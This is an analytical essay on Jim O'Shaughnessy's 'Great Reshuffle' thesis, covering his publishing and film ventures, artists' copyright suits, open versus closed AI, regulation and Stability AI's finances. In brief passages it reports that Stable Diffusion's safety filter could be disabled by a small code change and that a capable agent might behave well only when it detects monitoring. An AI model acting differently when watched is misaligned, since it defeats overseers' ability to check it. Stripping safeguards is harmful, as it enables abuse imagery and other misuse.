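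The catalogue gives prices and endorsements but no sales figures. Soni aims to make authors millionaires. On the figures above, an author would need to sell about 146,000 hardbacks at Infinite Books to become one, compared with about 358,000 at a royalty of 10 percent of list price.

### Infinite Films

O'Shaughnessy makes the same argument about film. AI can take over tedious jobs such as colour matching, which makes scenes shot on cloudy and sunny days look alike, and people can shoot impressive footage on a phone. Everyone who works on an Infinite Films production is supposed to own a share of it. He promised Ritholtz there would be no "Hollywood accounting", the studios' habit of charging so many expenses to a film that it never shows a profit. But these shares also pay out only after the company has recovered its costs. Most films never earn their costs back, so a small share of one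 film is a poor substitute for wages.

Infinite Films' clearest success is *Flipside*, a documentary that premiered at the Toronto film festival in 2023 and found a distributor. It shows that the company can pick a good project, but not that AI lets outsiders into the film business. The director, Chris Wilcha, was already an experienced filmmaker, and the film reached the public through traditional gatekeepers, a festival and a distributor.

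Established companies can use the new tools too. O'Shaughnessy told Jorgenson that old publishers' structure makes it almost impossible for them to innovate broadly. Yet Publishers Weekly reported in spring 2026 that the romance publisher Harlequin was turning 40 of its titles into AI-generated video series. Harlequin owns thousands of stories and readers already know its name, so cheap production may help it more than it helps a newcomer. O'Shaughnessy also expects the old publishers to buy any newcomer that succeeds, which would leave them in charge.

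### Slop, taste and new gatekeepers

O'Shaughnessy expects AI to produce a "tsunami of slop" and thinks people with good taste will profit by helping others avoid it. He told Jorgenson that people like the two of them would pay almost anything for a service tailored to their tastes, and that OSV would launch one. He put the market at about 5 percent of the world's population, plus another 10 to 15 percent who aspire to join that group. The service could do well as a business and still leave at least 80 percent of people with the slop.

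Low-quality AI output has already reached music streaming. The French service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those plays to be fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties.

Large numbers of AI-generated tracks are being uploaded to Deezer, but listeners mostly don't hear them, partly because Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. A company that decides which songs its software may recommend has at least as much power as a record label had. If its detector flags a musician's work by mistake, the musician may never find out why so few people are listening.

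O'Shaughnessy admits that Infinite Books is also a gatekeeper, but says it selects for quality and interest, not political agreement. Soni says it turns down more pitches than it accepts, and the company describes itself on its own page as "small by design". This selectiveness isn't a fault, because a rejected author can try another publisher or self-publish, and has more choices than in 1990. But careful selection still takes a lot of attention, even with AI, so good curators will have to reject most of what they receive.

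His claims about taste are harder to reconcile with how the company works. He says taste can't be automated, and told Jorgenson that nobody can put a metric on it. Yet when Infinite Books tested covers for *Dispatches from Grief*, the whole team preferred an artistic design, while panels of 50 to 200 people kept choosing a selfie of the author and her daughter. The team used the selfie. He could reply that a cover is marketing, while taste matters for choosing and improving the book itself. That is a fair distinction, but audience tests also work on titles, and Infinite Books already runs them. If they work on opening chapters too, taste may be worth less than he thinks.

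Its marketing has a similar problem. Before publishing a biography of the mathematician Claude Shannon, Soni emailed about 14,000 academics in relevant fields and got no negative replies. OSV is building a tool to do this for every book. Well-targeted personal emails work because they are rare, and if every publisher has the same tool, academics will soon start deleting them.

### The artists' objection

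Many artists object that AI companies trained their models on millions of pictures without asking or paying the people who made them, and now sell a service that can undercut those people. This matters for O'Shaughnessy's thesis because he expects independent creators to be among the winners. An illustrator gains little from being able to make pictures cheaply if clients can get passable imitations of her style for almost nothing.

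His replies are mostly historical. He told Ritholtz in 2025 that orchestras once took out full-page advertisements claiming that recorded music wasn't real music. The American musicians' union ran a famous campaign of this kind around 1930, against recorded sound in cinemas. The cinema musicians were right to worry, because most of them lost their jobs. He also said that Ned Ludd, the machine-breaker, ended up working on one of the new looms and preferred it, but Ludd was probably a legend. Orchestras also had to agree to make a record and could charge for it, whereas the artists complain that nobody gave them that choice.

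O'Shaughnessy has a better reply in Wand, a start-up in which he has invested. Artists give it their own drawings, get variations back and continue working from those. One artist told him that the tool had led to an idea they would never have had alone. This shows that AI can help artists, but it doesn't settle the question of consent. Wand works with general image models, and O'Shaughnessy said he would prefer it to use ones like Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures collected from across the web.

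The courts have not settled it either. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London, but during the trial it dropped its main claim, which was about training, for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy and upheld only a narrow trademark claim about watermarks. Getty later won permission to appeal on the copyright point. In California, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI in 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024.

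American law on AI training is still unclear. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reported that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies had made fair use of books, though one of them said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and Publishers Weekly reported that authors and publishers hoped this would push AI companies to pay for what they use. But that settlement was about pirated books, so it doesn't establish that a company needs permission to train on a book it has bought.

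### The fellowships

O'Shaughnessy also looks for overlooked talent directly. His $100,000 fellowships come with no conditions, and a larger number of people get $10,000 grants. Recipients don't have to give O'Shaughnessy Ventures (OSV) a stake in what they make, or even the first chance to invest. He took the number of fellowships, 12, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, in which an island sends out 12 explorers to bring back knowledge. OSV's *Inside OSV* puts the annual budget at about $1.2 million, which 12 full fellowships alone would use up, so either the grants are paid for separately or there are fewer fellows in some years.

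The projects are varied. Nat and Martha Sharpe, a couple unhappy with their local public schools, made a documentary, now on YouTube, about alternatives. A refugee in Ireland got money for an app to help people deal with the bureaucracy in their own language, and a doctor is working on one that reads vital signs through a phone camera. One man in Africa used a grant to develop cheap sanitary pads from banana leaves, and by 2024 was turning the project into a company. O'Shaughnessy says the fellows also help each other. At one gathering, a writer spent an hour and a half giving a scientist a new marketing plan for her home test of babies' stools.

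Some of these people would have struggled to get money from a bank or a university, and for them $10,000 may have mattered a lot. But it is difficult to say how much the money changed, because O'Shaughnessy selected the successes himself and talented people often find another way. The quantum-computing researcher who won one of the first fellowships, for example, already had what O'Shaughnessy called strong proof of work.

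He could find out fairly cheaply. He told Ritholtz he would give most of the applicants a fellowship if he could, which suggests OSV turns down many applicants about as good as the ones it funds. OSV could pick the obvious winners as usual, draw lots among the next 50 for the remaining grants, and check on everyone three years later.

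## Open and closed AI, and how the thesis has been received

O'Shaughnessy's optimism about the Great Reshuffle depends on who ends up controlling AI. In the 2023 conversation that Neuwirth published, O'Shaughnessy said the period could go in two broad directions, open or closed. Open models are those whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. People can use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through the maker's service.

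O'Shaughnessy feared that closed development of AI would lead to a "panopticon", Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where one guard could watch every cell. He said he didn't want to have to trust a few people who claimed to have his best interests at heart. He imagined that open development would lead to a "human colossus", a loose network that anyone could join, and a burst of creativity that would make the Renaissance look like "a walk in the park".

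### AI for everyone

O'Shaughnessy wants AI "for everyone" partly because of inequality. He said that incomes and assets are already very unequal, and that unequal access to AI would add a gap in "applied intelligence". If AI makes its users 30 percent more productive and their pay rises to match, someone earning $100,000 who gets AI would then earn $130,000. That is 2.6 times the pay of someone earning $50,000 without AI, up from twice as much. If both got AI, the ratio would stay at two.

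But this assumes everyone gains equally from the same tool. If AI is a variance amplifier, as O'Shaughnessy says the internet is, giving it to everyone could still widen the gap.

Nadig asked how everyone could have AI when OpenAI was reportedly spending about $100 million a month on computing. O'Shaughnessy answered that small models could already run on a phone, that new training methods would be cheaper, and that companies like Apple would probably give AI away with their devices. A free assistant from Apple would bring AI to more people, but it would still be closed AI because Apple would control it, and it would have access to the user's calendar and contacts.

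He also expected every country to want a national model trained on its own cultural norms and taboos. He hoped governments would offer these models to all their citizens. That fits badly with his fear of the panopticon, since somebody would have to decide what the official model treats as taboo. When Nadig asked whether people might use "renegade" versions instead, O'Shaughnessy said only "maybe".

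The choice between open and closed AI is also not binary. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the Wisconsin Law Review that openness is "neither all or nothing nor inherently good or evil". A developer can publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret, or publish both under a licence that forbids commercial use. Anyone with the weights can run the model without asking the developer, which largely addresses O'Shaughnessy's worry about control, but if the training data is secret, they still can't find out what the model learned from.

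His best evidence for openness is Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released with its weights in August 2022. He told Ritholtz in 2024 that an explosion of creativity followed almost immediately, and compared this to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the web because so many people work on it. The comparison works well for tinkering but less well for safety, because a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of Linux, while nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in that way.

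### Fire alarms and fire departments

Nadig thought the worries about controlling AI were real, and asked what the public should be concerned about. O'Shaughnessy talked mostly about fraud. Scammers can copy a voice from recordings, and he had published about 178 podcast episodes they could use. A 90-year-old would probably fall for a video call from someone who looked and sounded like a relative. He also expected fake videos in politics, corporate espionage and attempts to destroy competitors.

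O'Shaughnessy thinks none of this justifies a ban, because technology is neutral and people use it for good or evil. He compares AI to fire, which is dangerous but which people protect themselves from with alarms, exits and fire departments. He said that AI needs countermeasures too, and that several companies he was involved with were looking for them.

O'Shaughnessy doesn't apply the neutrality principle consistently. He called nuclear bombs evil because their only purpose is to kill people and destroy property. So he really cares about the balance between a technology's good and bad uses, and that balance can change as AI becomes more capable.

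The history of fire also involves much more regulation than he suggests. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament made Londoners rebuild in brick or stone. A 1911 fire at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist factory, where a locked door had blocked one way out, killed 146 people, and the state then passed a series of workplace safety laws. Fire departments work alongside strict building rules, many of which lawmakers wrote only after people had died.

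Open models are harder to contain than closed ones because their developers can't recall them. If someone misuses a closed model, its maker can close the account or change the model. People who downloaded Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter with a small change to the code. In October 2023, the month Neuwirth published the conversation, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely available image models to make pictures of child sexual abuse. ABC News' *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO* (2024) listed misuse among Stability AI's problems.

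How much this matters depends on the harm. Voice-copying software is already widespread, so restricting new models would do little to stop scams that use it. Families can agree on a password and banks can delay suspicious transfers, whichever model the scammer used. Countermeasures would be much less reassuring if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because one user could do enormous damage before anyone responded.

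The fire analogy is weakest for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) helped organise a panel on recent "containment failures" by such agents, where its director of US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent "in a matter of weeks". If an agent does something its user neither wanted nor expected, it makes little sense to put all the blame on the user. Unlike a fire, a capable agent might also behave well only when it detects monitoring.

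Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate, because companies' voluntary reports had not been enough. The European Union already has a similar rule. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, although the scope of this duty depends on one disputed definition. Mandatory reporting is much like a law requiring fire alarms, so O'Shaughnessy could support it without giving up his analogy.

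### When to regulate

Nadig then raised an argument he had heard from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thinks human cloning is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Cloning and embryo editing could do a lot of good, but countries have restricted them anyway. O'Shaughnessy agreed that gene editing should be "heavily regulated", with "very bright line rules", even though he hoped the gene-editing tool CRISPR would cure sickle-cell disease. AI was "nowhere near that yet", he said, because its uses were narrow and nobody was using it to create new forms of our species. If those questions arose, he wanted to be part of the conversation.

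About a month later, British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease. Strict rules had not prevented the advance he was hoping for.

AI has since moved much closer to the point at which he said the conversation should start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a statement by senior figures at the main Western laboratories, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace it. An AI that designs better AIs would fall somewhere between a narrow tool and a new form of our species.

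O'Shaughnessy's later comments are mostly about who would benefit from regulation. Reason's notes to its February 2025 interview with him list AI policy among the things that went wrong under President Biden, and include a separate segment on regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, from 2026, he said the makers of the biggest models were making "desperate attempts for regulatory capture". He also admitted to "a little bit of trepidation" about the world ahead when he introduced the writer and founder Dan Shipper in The OSVerse's *How I Learned To Stop Worrying and Love The Allocation Economy*.

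Others share his suspicion. Techdirt quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the White House would accept Anthropic's and OpenAI's case for tighter restrictions, which could cement those two companies' lead. But these executives have their own reasons to oppose the restrictions, because their companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and several make open models or supply hardware.

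A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about it, so it helps to ask who would pay. Requiring incident reports only for the most advanced models costs the leading laboratories money and spares most start-ups. Requiring everyone to get a licence before training a model would mainly burden start-ups. O'Shaughnessy has a stronger case where rules affect open models, because a developer who gives a model away can't see what happens on other people's computers and would struggle to report incidents.

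### Stability AI

O'Shaughnessy also stood to gain financially if customers chose open models. He became involved with Stability AI in September 2022 and was its executive chairman by October 2023. He told Ritholtz that the company caught his eye because he already had a "very pointed point of view" against control by a few, so his belief may well have come before his financial interest.

*Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) describes Stability AI's rapid rise and fall. In the summer of 2022, its small early backers valued the company at $100 million. Weeks later, the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million round that valued it at $1 billion. Former employees described a business with no structure that gave its models away while looking for revenue elsewhere.

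Coatue and Lightspeed left Stability's boardroom in autumn 2023, while O'Shaughnessy stayed. On 24 October, eleven days after Neuwirth published the conversation with Nadig, Coatue demanded that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, step down and that the company negotiate a sale. Fortune (2023) reported in November that Stability had approached the AI start-ups Cohere and Jasper, and that Cohere had declined to talk.

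Mostaque resigned in March 2024. In Stability AI's announcement, O'Shaughnessy, the company's chairman, thanked Mostaque for his commitment to the open-source movement. The company had sales of $11 million in 2023, according to BusinessCloud. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* reported that the company lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024, on revenue of less than $5 million.

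A group of investors rescued Stability AI that June. BusinessCloud cites reports that suppliers agreed to drop $100 million of debt and a potential $300 million in future obligations. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, replaced O'Shaughnessy as chairman, though Stability AI (2024) named O'Shaughnessy's firm, OSV, among the investors in the rescue. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas expected the deal to shrink some existing investors' stakes.

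The company has recovered since then. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 its new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, told a conference that it had no debt and "triple digit growth", though he wouldn't disclose its revenue. In August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million in funding. Its list of backers does not include OSV, but O'Shaughnessy may still hold his stake.

The crisis was partly due to bad management, so it can't all be blamed on openness. But O'Shaughnessy had compared Stability's business, in talking to Nadig, to that of Red Hat, which sells support for Linux. Thousands of outside programmers help write Linux, and other companies pay many of them. Stability, by contrast, had to pay to train its own models and then gave them away. By June 2024 people had downloaded Stable Diffusion more than 150 million times, but the company still couldn't cover its costs.

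A company can give models away much more easily if it has another source of income, as Meta does with advertising. Choudary told O'Shaughnessy that Chinese developers try to make models cheap so that they can earn money from robotics and production systems built on top of them. If he's right, open AI may depend on a few rich sponsors, any of whom could decide not to release their next model. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

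Stability has moved closer to the gatekeepers. Its investors include the three biggest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, and although it still releases open music models, it now trains them on licensed recordings. Musicians may well prefer this arrangement because the recordings are used with permission, but it is an odd result for a company that O'Shaughnessy backed to keep AI out of the hands of a few.

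### Two forecasts from October 2023

O'Shaughnessy told Nadig that large corporations would demand "100% transparency" and would not trust a closed model like ChatGPT. He expected them to prefer open models running behind their own firewalls.

So far he has been wrong about this. In a late 2025 survey of American businesses by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, open models had 11 percent of usage, down from 19 percent a year earlier. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result, but other evidence supports it. a16z, a venture capital firm that favours open models, cites research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models kept about 80 percent of the usage they studied even though open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance. They estimated that switching to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more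 than 70 percent and saved customers $25 billion.

Customers are passing up such large savings, which suggests that they care a lot about the last 10 percent of performance, or about convenience. Many companies also turned out to want privacy more than transparency, and a contract can provide privacy. In August 2023, two months before the forecast, OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT with a promise not to train on customers' data. O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that he used OpenAI's models and other commercial ones himself.

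O'Shaughnessy could blame cultural lag for companies' continued use of closed models, and open models are cheaper, which gives companies a good reason to switch eventually. But the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and many of them are Chinese, which makes some Western companies wary. Companies that handle very sensitive data may prefer to run an open model themselves, so his argument could be right about them but wrong about large companies in general.

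His other forecast was a phone agent, which he expected "maybe this year". He had some reason for confidence, because that same week O'Shaughnessy Ventures (2023) announced that it had hired an engineer, Mykhailo Marynenko, to work on a digital assistant that would learn from its user. In 2024 he was still describing such an agent to Ritholtz in the future tense. In episode 300 of his podcast (The OSVerse, 2026), an AI able to rearrange a day's to-do list around meetings was still something that "would be great".

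O'Shaughnessy was right that AI agents would be able to book a table. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could do this through a web browser, at first only for Americans on its $200-a-month plan. But he had said the job needed only "a tiny model" that already fitted on a phone, whereas Operator was a closed model running in OpenAI's data centres. This difference matters more than the missed date, because cheap models on everyone's phone were his main answer to Nadig's question about the haves and have-nots.

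### Who took up the idea

The phrase has spread mainly among investors and podcasters. Peters-Golden (2023), in *VettaFi Viewpoints*, used it to advertise Nadig's interview, telling readers that AI plays a key part in the "Great Reshuffle". Primary went further, promising that the reshuffle would create "trillions in alpha", or returns above the market's. Primary's business is backing start-ups against established companies, so it has a reason to like the idea.

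Several of O'Shaughnessy's interviewers also had ties to him. Ritholtz disclosed that his wealth-management firm was one of the first to test Canvas, the software O'Shaughnessy's former company built, and kept more than $1 billion on it. Ritholtz asked what Stability AI did but not about its finances, although Fortune had reported months earlier that the company was looking for a buyer. O'Shaughnessy was a paying supporter of Warp News, and his son conducted the interview that launched OSV. None of these outlets published a sustained criticism of the thesis.

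Nadig pushed O'Shaughnessy hardest on AI, suggesting he might be "a little bit Pollyanna", or too optimistic, about it. O'Shaughnessy denied this and said he was being realistic. He said there would be plenty of problems, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was not a serious person, but that the good uses "vastly outweigh the bad".

He was right to reject the label, since he had just listed several serious harms. But he never explained how he weighed the good against the bad. His main example of the good was protein folding, where he said humans had got nowhere in 60 years before AI solved the problem in about six months. In fact, AlphaFold, the AI system that made the breakthrough, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and put in a public database. That database is a better argument for openness than the one he gave, though it took the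 money and staff of Google's DeepMind, one of the few companies he worries about, to use the data.
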